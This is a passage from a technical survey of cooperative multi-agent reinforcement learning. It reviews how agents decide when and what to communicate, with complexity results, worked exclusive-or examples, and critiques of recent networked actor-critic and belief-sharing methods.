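Later methods still build on the 2019 result. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), for example, uses the same decay bound to justify truncated value functions. In *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Syed and Bai (2025) instead work out exactly which agents' states an agent's value depends on.

Syed and Bai describe a team by three graphs: who influences whose next state, who observes whom, and whose state and action affect whose reward. From these they build a Bayesian network, which has a node for every state, action and reward at every time step and an arrow for every direct influence. The agents reached by tracing the arrows back from all of agent i's future rewards form its value dependency set. Syed and Bai prove that agent i's value function depends only on the states and actions of the agents in this set, so a critic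 can ignore all other agents without error.

How much this saves depends on the direction of influence. Suppose eight machines form a production line in which each machine affects only the next, observes only itself, and is rewarded for its own output. The third machine's value then depends only on the first three machines, whatever the discount factor. In the spreading process, influence runs both ways, so over a long enough period every agent's set contains the whole line. The same happens in one of Syed and Bai's test problems, a building where heat passes through the walls between rooms.

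For such dense cases, they cut off the network after a limited number of steps, which makes the method approximate again. They report that the shortened version learned faster than the exact one when there were many agents.

This approach drops the conditions on γ, τ and the strength of interaction, and it allows any network and continuous states. But the designer has to know the three graphs, and there is no proof that learning converges, though Syed and Bai prove that their estimate of the policy gradient has lower variance than one that uses all agents' information.

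### Continuous states and actions

A table cannot list every value of a continuous state, such as a temperature or voltage. Wang and colleagues replace tables with critics that are weighted sums of a fixed number of random wave-shaped functions of the nearby states and actions. In each round, an agent sends its critic's weights to the agents within a set distance. A critic with 500 such functions has 501 weights, including one for the reward, regardless of how finely the states vary. But the number of functions needed for a given accuracy can still grow exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood.

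Their theory needs neither an entropy bonus nor a limit of ½ on interaction, and it allows rewards to depend on neighbours. On a line, it also drops the condition on γ. On other graphs, it replaces that condition with (Δ − 1)ρ < 1, where Δ is the maximum number of neighbours an agent has and ρ is the factor by which influence fades per link. This is needed because the number of agents at a given distance can grow by a factor of Δ − 1 with each link. On a square grid, where Δ = 4, ρ has to be below ⅓. The delay argument guarantees this only if γ is also below ⅓, even for own-state policies. For larger γ, the theory requires the assumption that influence fades faster than the delay argument implies.

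The agents must also know the transition and reward functions in their part of the network, apart from random noise, and they need independent samples of the whole system's behaviour. Again, the policies are only guaranteed to approach a stationary point to within some error.

The experiments nevertheless give the most direct measurement of what distant states are worth. Nine agents on a line each try to keep a number close to zero while random noise disturbs it and each neighbour pulls it towards its own value. This system is simple enough to calculate the best linear rule for choosing actions from all nine states, and Wang and colleagues searched numerically for the best rules with a narrower view. The table shows discounted returns per agent, where values closer to zero are better:

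| | Own state | Own and direct neighbours' states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule found | −2.795 | −2.7134 | −2.7132 |
| Learned policy, mean of five runs | −2.863 | −2.728 | −2.725 |

The learned policies are harder to compare because they also differ in their critics. An adaptation of the 2018 networked actor-critic, for instance, scored −2.756 with the same view as the policy in the middle column. Wang and colleagues used a simpler critic here than the one they analyse, and the system violates several of their assumptions, so the results don't test the theorem.

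The first row involves no learning, so differences between critics don't affect it. Agents that see only themselves do about 3 percent worse than agents that see everything. Adding the direct neighbours' states recovers nearly all of that loss, and adding the remaining agents' states improves performance by less than a hundredth of a percent.

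## Two agents with private states and a price on each message

Agents with localized policies receive their neighbours' current states at every step, even when this information doesn't change what they do. If each message has a price, agents can instead decide when learning a teammate's state is worth that price. *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2000), a technical report from the University of Massachusetts, made this decision part of the planning problem.

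### Paying to know the other agent's state

In the model, agents X and Y each see their own local state but not the other's. An agent's next local state depends only on its own current state and action. The agents are connected only through the reward, which depends on the global state and the joint action.

Each time step has two parts. The agents first decide whether to communicate and then, once any messages have arrived, choose their actions. Messages arrive instantly and intact, and they contain only local states. Xuan and colleagues give three examples of communication:

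| Type | Sender learns the other's state | Other agent learns the sender's state |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | no | yes |
| Query | yes | no |
| Sync | yes | yes |

With a fixed price c, the team maximises

E[ Σₜ r(s(t), a(t)) − c × (number of communications) ]

If the agents sync at every step, both always know the global state. They then face an ordinary Markov decision process, and each can solve it alone and reach the same plan if both break ties the same way. The agents in this model can therefore buy full observability at a price of c per step.

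Planning becomes much harder when the agents communicate less. An agent's best decision can then depend on everything it has seen, done and heard since the start, because all of it helps the agent guess where the other agent is and what that agent believes.

### Two robots that try to meet

In Xuan and colleagues' example, two robots try to meet on a four-by-four grid. Robot X starts in the top-left corner and robot Y in the bottom-right, so they can meet after three moves each. A robot moves as intended with probability q; otherwise it slips to another neighbouring square or gets stuck. The team earns a prize that shrinks by a factor β with every step, and nothing if the robots have not met by a deadline T. Each sync costs c, and moves are free.

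Even this problem is too large to solve exactly. At each step, a robot has five actions, up to five squares where it can end up, two communication choices and 16 positions that the other robot might report, so each history can continue in up to 800 ways.

Xuan and colleagues therefore compared two simple rules. Under "no news is good news", the robots agree on a meeting point halfway between them and stay silent as long as each step brings them closer to it. If a robot fails to make progress, it syncs, and both head for a new meeting point. Under "silent commitment", the robots choose a meeting point at the start and keep trying to reach it until the deadline, without ever communicating.

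Under the first rule, a robot that hears nothing knows that the other is on course, and it learns this without any communication cost.

When messages were free, "no news is good news" earned more than silent commitment in most settings. As the price rose, this advantage shrank, and silent commitment eventually earned more. This happened at a lower price when movement was reliable, because the robots then had less uncertainty that messages could remove. For prices from 0 to 5, all expected rewards were between 87.6 and 89 at q = 0.96, and between 68 and 75 at q = 0.8.

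When the deadline was very short, silent commitment did slightly better because a robot that slipped had no time to carry out a new plan. With plenty of time, the two rules performed similarly again because a robot could recover from a slip on its own. When the prize shrank quickly, the fixed message price took up a larger share of it, so Xuan and colleagues advise agents in urgent tasks to communicate early.

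Neither rule compared here is optimal. An optimal team would never do worse than silent commitment, because it could always ignore a message or choose not to send one. "No news is good news" falls behind because its robots sync after every setback, whatever the price and however little time remains. A better rule would weigh the price of each sync against its expected benefit, but calculating that benefit brings back the planning problem that was too large to solve.

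### How much harder planning becomes

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable in general. They studied jointly observable systems without a separate channel for messages. In these systems, deciding whether a team can reach a given reward is NEXP-complete even with two agents, if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in exponential time.

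Suppose an agent has two actions and receives one of two observations per step. Over five steps, it must choose an action for each of 31 possible histories, so it has 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies.

The proof uses a puzzle in which a large square board must be filled with tiles, and only certain types may lie next to each other. Each agent is privately assigned one square and must name a tile for it. The team incurs a penalty if the answers conflict, for example if both agents have the same square but name different tiles. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. Planning for the team is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a tiling exists. The board can be enormous even if its description is short, since 30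 bits are enough to specify a side length of a billion squares.

If the agents could talk for free, they would compare squares and would only have to make two tiles fit. This is the gap between free messages and none that Pynadath and Tambe found. Their full results also cover messages with a price and teams that observe less. Each entry below is the class for which the planning problem is complete:

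| | Every agent sees the global state | Jointly observable | Partly hidden even from the pooled team | No observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at any price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

P stands for polynomial time, here polynomial in the number of global states. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, and planning for a single agent with partial observations is among the hardest of them. A channel with a price does not make planning easier in the worst case, because the price may be too high for the agents to use it.

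The last column shows that an easier planning problem is not always better for the team. Switching off all sensors lowers the problem's complexity from NEXP to NP, but the team will usually receive less reward.

The NEXP result describes the hardest problems in a class. The meeting robots belong to a more restricted class because neither robot affects the other's movement. According to Goldman and Zilberstein, problems with restrictions such as independent transitions range in difficulty between P and NEXP.

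Teams can also avoid the full problem by fixing how the agents act and deciding only whether to send a particular message. Tambe's STEAM system, for example, handles announcements that the team has reached its goal. An agent sends the announcement if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that some teammates have not noticed, C_mt is the cost if they carry on regardless, and C_c is the price of the message. With τ = 0.2 and C_mt = 10, the announcement is worth sending at any price below 2. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a significant range of problems. Their own rule compares the team's expected rewards with and without the announcement, which is more accurate, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

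### Two bits and one answer

In a smaller example, we can calculate exactly what messages are worth. The example and its numbers do not come from the papers.

Two agents each hold a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each must name the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The team earns a reward of 1 if both agents are right and 0 otherwise, and the agents do not see their rewards while they act.

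Without messages, the best the agents can do is agree in advance to say 0, which earns 0.5 on average. If only agent 1 sends its bit, agent 2 knows the answer, but agent 1 still has to guess, so the team still earns 0.5. If both send their bits, the team earns 1. Messages therefore raise the reward only when both agents send them. An agent that considered only the benefit of its own message, assuming that the other stayed silent, would never send its bit.

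If the bits are redrawn at every step, the agents should exchange them whenever two messages cost less than 0.5, or 0.25 each.

Now suppose the bits persist, and each flips with probability 0.1 per step. One step after an exchange, both agents can repeat the old answer, which is still right if neither or both of the bits have flipped. The probability of this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Alternatively, each agent can combine its own current bit with the other's old one. Each agent is then right with probability 0.9, but both are right only if neither bit has flipped, which has probability 0.81.

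| Steps since the exchange | One agent right, using its own current bit | Both right, using their own current bits | Both right, repeating the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Using fresh information thus makes each agent more accurate but the team less successful. The old answer is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. If both agents use it and it is wrong, the team loses no more reward than if only one agent were wrong. An agent that updates on its own bit may no longer give the same answer as the other. This result depends on the reward. If the team earned half a point for each correct agent, using the current bits would be better, with an average reward of 0.90 instead of 0.82 after one step.

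The agents now have to choose how often to exchange bits. If they do so every step, they earn 1 − 2c per step, where c is the price of one message. If they do so every second step, they are right with probability 1 and 0.82 in turn, so they earn 0.91 − c on average. Exchanging every step is therefore better if c is below 0.09. The same calculation for longer intervals gives the best fixed schedule at each price:

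| Price per message | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| below 0.09 | every step |
| 0.09 to 0.21 | every second step |
| 0.21 to 0.32 | every third step |
| 0.32 to 0.69 | every fourth step or less often |
| above 0.69 | never |

The upper limit on the price comes from adding up the benefits of a single exchange. The exchange raises the chance of success by 0.5 at first, and this gain is multiplied by 0.64 at each later step, for a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 1.39. Since an exchange takes two messages, the limit is about 0.69 per message. It is only 0.25 when the bits are redrawn, because the information is then useful for less time.

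Timing also affects the probability of success, even when the number of messages is the same. It is 0.91 if both agents send a message every second step and 0.90 if they take turns, sending one message per step.

These limits apply only to schedules fixed in advance. After one initial exchange, each agent could instead send its bit only when it flips. Silence then means that the bit hasn't changed, so both agents always know both bits. They send 0.2 messages per step and earn 1 − 0.2c, so at any price below 2.5 they do better than if they never communicated. At a price of 0.2, they earn 0.96 per step, compared with 0.71 for the best fixed schedule.

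This rule relies on a perfect channel. If a message gets lost, the receiver takes the silence to mean that the bit has not changed. The team then gives wrong answers until that bit flips again, which takes ten steps on average.

### Asking only near the doorway

In many tasks, agents need each other's states only in certain places. *QueryPOMDP* (Melo, Spaan and Witwicki) gives the example of two robots in separate rooms that have to swap sides through a narrow doorway. A robot can ask for the other's position, but each request carries a penalty and may go unanswered.

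To keep planning manageable, each robot assumes that the other already sees the global state and follows the policy that would be best if both did, which is comparatively easy to compute. With the other robot's behaviour fixed, each robot faces a single-agent problem with partial observations, in which asking is another action. A standard approximate solver then computes when to ask and where to move.

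Melo and colleagues calculated this plan for one robot. When queries were free and movement was unreliable, the robot queried almost everywhere it went. When each query cost 0.3, it queried only near the doorway on its own side, where a collision was possible. The reported frequencies add up to about 7.7 queries per run when queries were free and 1.3 when they cost 0.3.

They then let both robots plan in this way on eight maps. A query cost 0.1 and succeeded 80 percent of the time in certain areas but never elsewhere. Reaching a goal earned 10, and meeting in a narrow passage cost 20. The table shows the total discounted reward on three of the maps:

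| Robots | Map 1 | Map 3 | CIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | −1.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Ask every third step | −0.1 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Ask every step | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Plan their queries | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| See the global state for free | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

On the two small maps, robots that planned their queries did nearly as well as robots that could see the global state. On CIT, a much larger map, the robots rarely got in each other's way, and even those that never asked did as well as those that saw everything. Asking at every step brought no benefit there and lowered the reward by 2.0, the sum of the 0.1 penalty per step at a discount factor of 0.95.

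Better timing explains only part of the advantage of planned queries on the small maps. Robots that planned their queries also kept estimating where the other robot was, so they could make better use of old answers, while robots that asked on a fixed schedule ignored the other robot whenever they had no answer. Testing a fixed schedule with the same kind of estimates would show how much the timing adds.

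Agents can also pay too much when each assumes the other sees everything. In the exclusive-or example with redrawn bits, each agent would expect the other to know the answer, so it would value a query at 0.5 and buy one at any price below that. But both agents would do this, so they would pay for two queries to get a joint gain of 0.5. At a price of 0.4, they would earn 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, less than the 0.5 they would earn if they never asked. Melo and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where agents seldom interact, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

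### Which patterns of knowledge keep learning tractable

Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, asked under which conditions agents can provably learn when to communicate, instead of looking for approximations. (This Liu is not the author of the smart-meter study. Zhang is Kaiqing Zhang, who led the 2018 work on networked actor-critics.) An information structure specifies what each agent knows and when. In their model, agents share some information automatically, such as all observations after a one-step delay, and can share more at a communication cost.

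The information structure is quasi-classical if each agent knows everything that was known to the agents whose actions influenced it. Without this property, actions can also serve as signals. A robot might take a detour just to tell a teammate something only the robot has seen, so a planner would have to consider what every movement could reveal.

Liu and colleagues show that learning to communicate remains intractable in general if the automatic sharing is not quasi-classical, because agents may find extra messages too expensive to fill the gaps. Even a quasi-classical structure is not sufficient. They need several further conditions, and for each of the following three they prove that the problem is hard in general without it:

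- Agents decide whether to share on the basis of common information only. They may send private information, but it must not influence the decision to send.
- Agents do not share or use past actions that had no effect on the state.
- Whichever agent is left out, the observations of the others still carry information about every part of the global state.

If the joint observations are also informative enough, these conditions preserve the quasi-classical structure whatever the agents decide to share. For several patterns of automatic sharing, an algorithm can then find a near-optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Some of these patterns need additional assumptions, for instance that the agents can efficiently solve the coordination problem within a single step.

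The first condition rules out the best strategy in the exclusive-or example. An agent that sends a message only when its bit flips bases that decision on private information, so its silence is informative. Agents that decide from common information alone cannot convey anything by staying silent. At a price of 0.2, they would get at most 0.71 per step instead of 0.96.

The third condition matters more for networks where each agent has a state the others can't sense. If only X can observe X's position, the other agents' observations contain no information about it, and the condition fails. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the meeting robots of 2000 or the exclusive-or example. It suits agents with different noisy views of a common state better than agents with private states.

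Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on two small benchmarks. In one, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors; in the other, two robots try to meet on a three-by-three grid. The agents always shared everything after one step and could pay to share it immediately. The table shows average rewards over ten steps, minus the price of messages:

| | Delayed sharing only | Price 0.1 | Price 0.05 | Price 0.01 | Immediate sharing, free |
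|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

In the tiger problem, agents earned more as messages became cheaper. Free immediate sharing earned 17 percent more than delayed sharing because agents received the same information one step sooner. The grid results follow the same pattern until messages are free, when the reward drops to 0.15. Pynadath and Tambe's proof implies that free information cannot make an optimal team worse off, so the drop must come from the learning algorithm or its approximations. One plausible explanation is that sharing more information gives agents more situations to learn about.

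### Learning what to say in fewer bits

So far, each message has contained a state or an observation, and agents have decided only whether to send it. Neural networks can also learn what to put in a message, but their messages are often lists of 32-bit numbers, and many methods can save bandwidth only by sending fewer messages. *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar et al., 2025) lets agents learn how many bits each message needs.

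Rounding a number to save bits makes training difficult because neural networks learn from small changes, which rounding hides. Kapoor and colleagues build on an earlier method that solves this with random noise known to both sender and receiver. Suppose the sender transmits 2.3 with a rounding width of 1, and the shared noise is 0.4. It adds the noise to get 2.7 and sends the whole number 2. The receiver takes the middle of the interval from 2 to 3 and subtracts the noise, which gives 2.1. Averaged over the noise, the received value equals the original, so during training the receiver's errors can guide the sender as if there had been no rounding.

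Shorter codes stand for smaller numbers, and the sender pays a penalty for each number z in its message:

log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

where δ is the rounding width. This expression approximates an upper limit on the expected number of bits. With δ = 1, it is 2.5 for z = 2.3 and 0.3 for z = 0.1. Agents can therefore save bits by using numbers near zero for things they often have to say.

Kapoor and colleagues first tested this on an eight-by-eight grid, where a stationary speaker tells a moving listener which square to go to. The goal was always one of six squares, with probabilities ranging from 0.3 to 51.5 percent. The listener always reached the goal. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, 15.98 bits for the rarest, and 4.75 bits overall.

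A fixed code for all 64 squares would need 6 bits, so the learned code is about a fifth shorter. But a fixed code for the six goals that occur would need only 3 bits, and the theoretical minimum for these probabilities is 1.81 bits. The agents had learned to give common goals short messages, but their code was far from efficient. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the penalty depends on the size of the numbers, not directly on how often each message occurs. The agents also had little chance to learn a short code for the rarest goal, which came up in only 52 training episodes, compared with more than 25,000 for the most common.

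The savings were much larger on standard benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues added the method to four existing communication algorithms and tested them on predator–prey, a traffic junction and simulated football. The method reduced the number of bits by a factor of 10 to 100,000, usually with similar or higher success rates. IC3Net's success rate in a football task rose by 467 percent. Results in the hardest tasks varied widely between the five training runs, and in a few cases rounding all messages to a fixed number of bits worked about as well.

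Part of this saving comes from how wasteful the original messages were, since nothing had encouraged those agents to use fewer than 32 bits per number. Kapoor and colleagues compare learned messages at different levels of precision, but they do not compare them with agents that send their positions in a compact code. The results therefore show that learned messages can be much shorter, but not that they use fewer bits than sending the state itself.

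Both agents also need identical random numbers at every step. If the numbers differ, the receiver subtracts the wrong noise and misreads the message. Kapoor and colleagues leave this risk for future work. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, tested learned messages on channels that lose information. They compressed the messages with the discrete cosine transform, a standard signal-processing technique, and report that agents still performed well under heavy compression.

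## Networked learners without the global state

In the 2018 networked actor-critic algorithm, agents average their critics over a communication graph. This works because every agent computes the same features from the same global state. Four algorithms from 2025 and 2026 still use a communication graph but don't assume that every agent can see the global state.

Two of the four papers use messages to rebuild the state or a substitute for it. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed, 2025), agents exchange beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible global state. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026), they pass processed observations over several links. The other two papers leave the state unknown. In *Networked Agents in the Dark*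 (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) and *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025), agents learn from their own observations and share only what they have learned.

| | What neighbours exchange in training | How often | After training | What replaces the visible state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhaikhan and colleagues | Beliefs, critic parameters, importance ratios | Every step, with several rounds for the ratios | Beliefs | Known sensor models, a slowly changing state, a connected graph |
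| Shaik and colleagues | Vectors computed from observations, attention parameters | Vectors in one or more rounds every step, parameters at every update | Vectors | A connected graph, a shared or averaged reward |
| Varela and colleagues | Value targets, critic and policy parameters | Targets after every episode, parameters typically after every tenth | Nothing | Similar agents |
| Bolliger and colleagues | Critic parameters | After every learning interval | Nothing | Visible joint actions, identical critic networks |

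### Agreeing on a belief

A single agent with an imperfect view can replace its history with a belief about the state. In a team, that belief is not enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that an agent must also predict the other agents' actions, which depend on histories it has not seen. *When to Communicate* (2026) traces the value of communication to the resulting differences between agents' beliefs.

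If agents shared every observation and action, they could all compute the same exact belief b. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) gives the update:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T is the transition function, O is the probability of the agents' joint observation, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. To run this update, an agent needs every agent's observations and a model of the environment.

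Zhaikhan and colleagues use a method called adaptive social learning, which needs less. Agent k starts with equal probabilities for all states. After each observation ξₖ, it updates its belief μₖ in two steps:

ψₖ(s) ∝ Lₖ(ξₖ | s) × μₖ(s)^(1−σ)

μₖ(s) ∝ Πⱼ ψⱼ(s)^c(j,k)

In the first step, the agent multiplies its old belief by the likelihood Lₖ, the probability of its observation in each state. The number σ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of old evidence. In the second step, the agent takes a weighted geometric mean of its own result and its neighbours' results.

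Suppose a ball is equally likely to be on the left, middle or right of three squares. Agent 1's sensor goes off with probability 0.8 if the ball is on the left or in the middle, and 0.2 otherwise. Agent 2's sensor does the same for the middle and right. If both go off, agent 1's belief after the first step is (4/9, 4/9, 1/9) and agent 2's is (1/9, 4/9, 4/9). Taking the normalised geometric average with equal weights gives both agents (¼, ½, ¼). The exact belief would be (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so averaging leaves the agents less confident than they should be, though they still consider the middle square most likely.

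Fading matters once the ball moves. Suppose it stays in the middle for 100 steps and then moves left, and the sensors always give their most likely readings. The agents then need 101 more steps to rate left as more likely than the middle if σ = 0, but only seven if σ = 0.1. A larger σ makes them faster still but easier to mislead with a few wrong readings.

Each agent then treats its most probable state as the true one and learns with the off-policy actor-critic of Suttle and colleagues. An earlier version of the method repeated the belief exchange many times before each learning step. The version by Zhaikhan and colleagues needs only one exchange per step, though agents still need several rounds to combine their importance ratios. After training, agents can stop sending ratios and critics, but they must keep exchanging beliefs because their policies take the estimated state as input.

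### What the agents must know, and the error bound

Each agent needs to know the likelihood of its own observations under every global state, but not the transition probabilities or the other agents' sensor models. For any two states, at least one agent must be able to tell them apart, and no observation may rule out a state. Given the state, the agents' observations must be independent of each other and of the past.

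The state must also change slowly. Let ε be the scale of the probability that it changes in one step. If σ is a suitable constant divided by ln(1/ε), the chance that an agent picks the wrong state eventually stays below about

κ ε ln(1/ε)

where κ is a constant. Reducing ε from 0.25 to 0.125 lowers this limit by only a quarter. At ε = 0.01, it is about 0.046κ.

Zhaikhan and colleagues compare the agents' average critic with the critic that the same algorithm would learn if it knew the state. The expected distance between the two is at most

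Ω Σₙ βₙ Bₙ

where βₙ is the critic's step size at step n and Bₙ is the limit on the state-estimation error. The factor Ω contains the largest individual importance ratio raised to the power N − 1. For ten agents and a largest ratio of 2, that is 512.

They prove that the sum is finite and conclude that performance can come arbitrarily close to that of agents who know the state. The proof does not support such a strong conclusion. It assumes step sizes that add up to C₁/(ε ln(1/ε)) for some constant C₁. Multiplying this by the long-run error κ ε ln(1/ε) gives C₁κ, which stays the same however slowly the state changes. A smaller C₁ would tighten the bound, but only because both critics would learn less. The bound for the policies includes the critics' bound, so it has the same problem.

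The experiment used a row of pistons that push a ball to the left. The state is the number of the piston below the ball, and each piston observes only whether the ball is above itself or a direct neighbour. With ε at 0.25 and 0.125, the estimated state was right most of the time, and errors occurred mainly just after the ball moved. Rewards stayed close to those of agents given the true state, and were closer for the smaller ε. The experiment did not compare these agents with ones that didn't share their beliefs, so it doesn't show how much sharing helps.

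The likelihoods in this test were rough. A piston that did not see the ball treated this as no information. When the ball is above piston 1, pistons 1 and 2 see it, but their sightings fit position 2 equally well. Only piston 3's failure to see the ball could distinguish the two positions, and the rule ignores it. The results were still good, which suggests that agents can manage with approximate sensor models, although the theory assumes exact ones. Zhaikhan and colleagues leave learning the likelihoods to future work.

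They defend the assumption that the state changes slowly by arguing that agents with partial views need time to gather evidence, and they suggest networks of maintenance machines and sensors as applications. But in the theory, ε is measured under the fixed policies that collect the training data. A team that has learned to push the ball well will move it faster, which makes the ball's position harder to track.

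Two agents with nearly the same belief can also pick different states if two states are almost equally likely. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) addresses such disagreements in planning. Each agent reasons about the information the others may have, so that all choose the same joint action, either with certainty or with some probability. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) uses no messages. Its agents feed largely similar observations into identical networks, which then produce similar estimates of the state. Those networks learn from the true states, so training still requires access to the global state.

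### Passing observations over several links

Shaik and colleagues' algorithm, DG-MAPPO, needs no list of states and no sensor models. At each time step, the agents build a substitute for the global observation:

1. Each agent i represents its observation as a vector hᵢ and sends it to its neighbours.
2. It gives each vector it holds, including its own, a score e(hᵢ, hⱼ) = qᵢ · LeakyReLU(Wᵢ[hᵢ, hⱼ]). Wᵢ and qᵢ are learned parameters, and LeakyReLU is a simple nonlinear function that shrinks negative numbers.
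3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted average of the vectors and applies another nonlinear function.
4. The agents repeat the exchange with the new vectors, for K rounds in total.
5. Each agent appends the final vector to its own observation and uses the combination as input to its policy and critic.

This weighting is called attention, because an agent can learn to give more weight to some neighbours than to others. After K rounds, an agent's vector can contain information from up to K links away. On the line 1–2–3, information from robot 3 reaches robot 1 in the second round. All K rounds have to finish before any agent can act.

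Each agent trains its own policy and critic on the team's reward. If rewards are private, the agents must first average them over the network. They also average their attention parameters with their neighbours' after each update, and are penalised when their final vectors differ from their neighbours'.

Shaik and colleagues call the result an approximation of the global state, but it may not be possible to recover the state from it. The final vector has the same length however many agents there are, and averaging can remove the information about which agent sent what. For example, if two robots swap places and get equal weights, the average stays the same. The vector is also trained only to help predict and earn rewards, without being compared with the true state. That may be all the agents need, but it means there is no error bound like the one for beliefs.

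Shaik and colleagues tested DG-MAPPO on ten combat maps from StarCraft. The table shows win rates in percent on four of them. The other three methods use central information during training, but their agents then act only on their own observations.

| Map | Agents | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m vs 6m | 5 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 88.7 |
| 6h vs 8z | 6 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
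| MMM2 | 10 | 81.8 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 98.9 |
| 25m | 25 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 86.9 | 95.3 |

DG-MAPPO had the best or joint best average on nine of the ten maps, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Shaik and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers. The larger problem with the comparison is that DG-MAPPO agents exchange messages during the battle and the other methods' agents don't, so DG-MAPPO's advantage could come from its agents having more information when they act. A centrally trained team with the same messages during execution would be a better comparison.

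### How many hops

Shaik and colleagues tested sparser networks by reducing the range of sight and communication from 9 units to 4. On 6h vs 8z, agents won 77.1 percent of battles with one round of messages, 83.7 percent with three and 83.8 percent with six. On MMM2, the win rate rose only from 90.6 percent with one round to 93.1 percent with ten.

One round may do so well because it reaches much of the team. Even with the shorter range, an agent's neighbours made up about half the team on average. The method assumes that the graph stays connected throughout a battle, but this average doesn't show whether it did.

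A simulated running animal with six joints is a better test of distance. Each joint is an agent that can message only the joints next to it. With one round of messages, the agents' returns were comparable to those of the centrally trained methods. They learned faster with three rounds, and with six they did better than those methods.

Attention helped most when agents exchanged few messages. On MMM2 and another map with ten agents, it did better than plain averaging when agents had one round of communication, but the two worked about equally well with many rounds. On 6h vs 8z, the penalty for differing from neighbours helped a lot with six rounds and only slightly with one.

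Removing the central learner doesn't necessarily save communication. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that central training is cheaper if every agent can reach the central learner directly. They argue that the advantage switches sides when links are short and data has to travel through other agents. Take a line of 20 agents with the central learner at one end. Relaying every agent's observation to it takes 0 + 1 + … + 19 = 190 transmissions per step. DG-MAPPO with ten rounds takes 19 × 2 × 10 = 380, and with one round 38. (The central learner must also send policies back, and DG-MAPPO agents must exchange attention parameters.)

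If the number of rounds grows in proportion to the team, both totals grow with the square of the number of agents. The linear growth that Shaik and colleagues claim requires a fixed number of rounds, so agents at opposite ends of a long line would never receive information from each other. DG-MAPPO also requires agents to keep exchanging messages after training. Shaik and colleagues answer that agents often need few rounds, and that using the same messages during and after training avoids training policies on information that later becomes unavailable.

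### What an averaged critic means when inputs differ

Agents can avoid communicating during execution if they average only what they learn. But it is not obvious what the average of two critics means when they were trained on different observations.

Suppose all agents use the same linear critic but apply it to their own observations oᵢ. Once their parameters agree, the average update is

(1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ φ(oᵢ)

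A single learner would make the same update if it treated all agents' records as its own experience. The averaged critic therefore estimates the reward an agent that sees o can expect for itself, averaged over the agents that see o. This can be useful when agents are interchangeable, because they learn from each other's experience. But the estimate isn't the team's value, because δᵢ contains only agent i's reward. In the doorway problem, where stepping aside reduces a robot's own reward by one unit but helps the team, the critic would score stepping aside as −1.

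Varela and colleagues therefore average the numbers that the critics learn to predict. In their method, DNA-MARL, each agent calculates a target for every time step of an episode:

yᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t+1) + γV(oᵢ(t+1); ωᵢ)

The agents average these targets over the network, and each trains its critic and policy with the result. At the doorway, if nothing happens afterwards, the averaged target is the team's mean gain of 1, so the robot learns to step aside. The agents don't have to send their observations. Varela and colleagues consider this important for applications such as power generation, where companies want to keep their cost curves private.

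DNA-MARL also periodically averages the parameters of critics and policies, which speeds up learning but requires similar agents, as the earlier example with two private bits shows. Agent 1's reward is x₁, agent 2's is −x₂, and each sees only its own bit. With averaged targets, both learn to predict (x₁ − x₂)/2. Each agent's best estimate from its own bit is x₁/2 − ¼ for agent 1 and ¼ − x₂/2 for agent 2. If they then average their parameters, the two estimates cancel out, and both critics predict 0 again.

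Varela and colleagues say that averaging critics requires agents to have the same observation space, and that averaging policies requires them to have the same action space. The agents in the example meet the first requirement, but averaging still fails because the same observation means opposite things for them. Agents therefore need similar roles as well as inputs of the same format.

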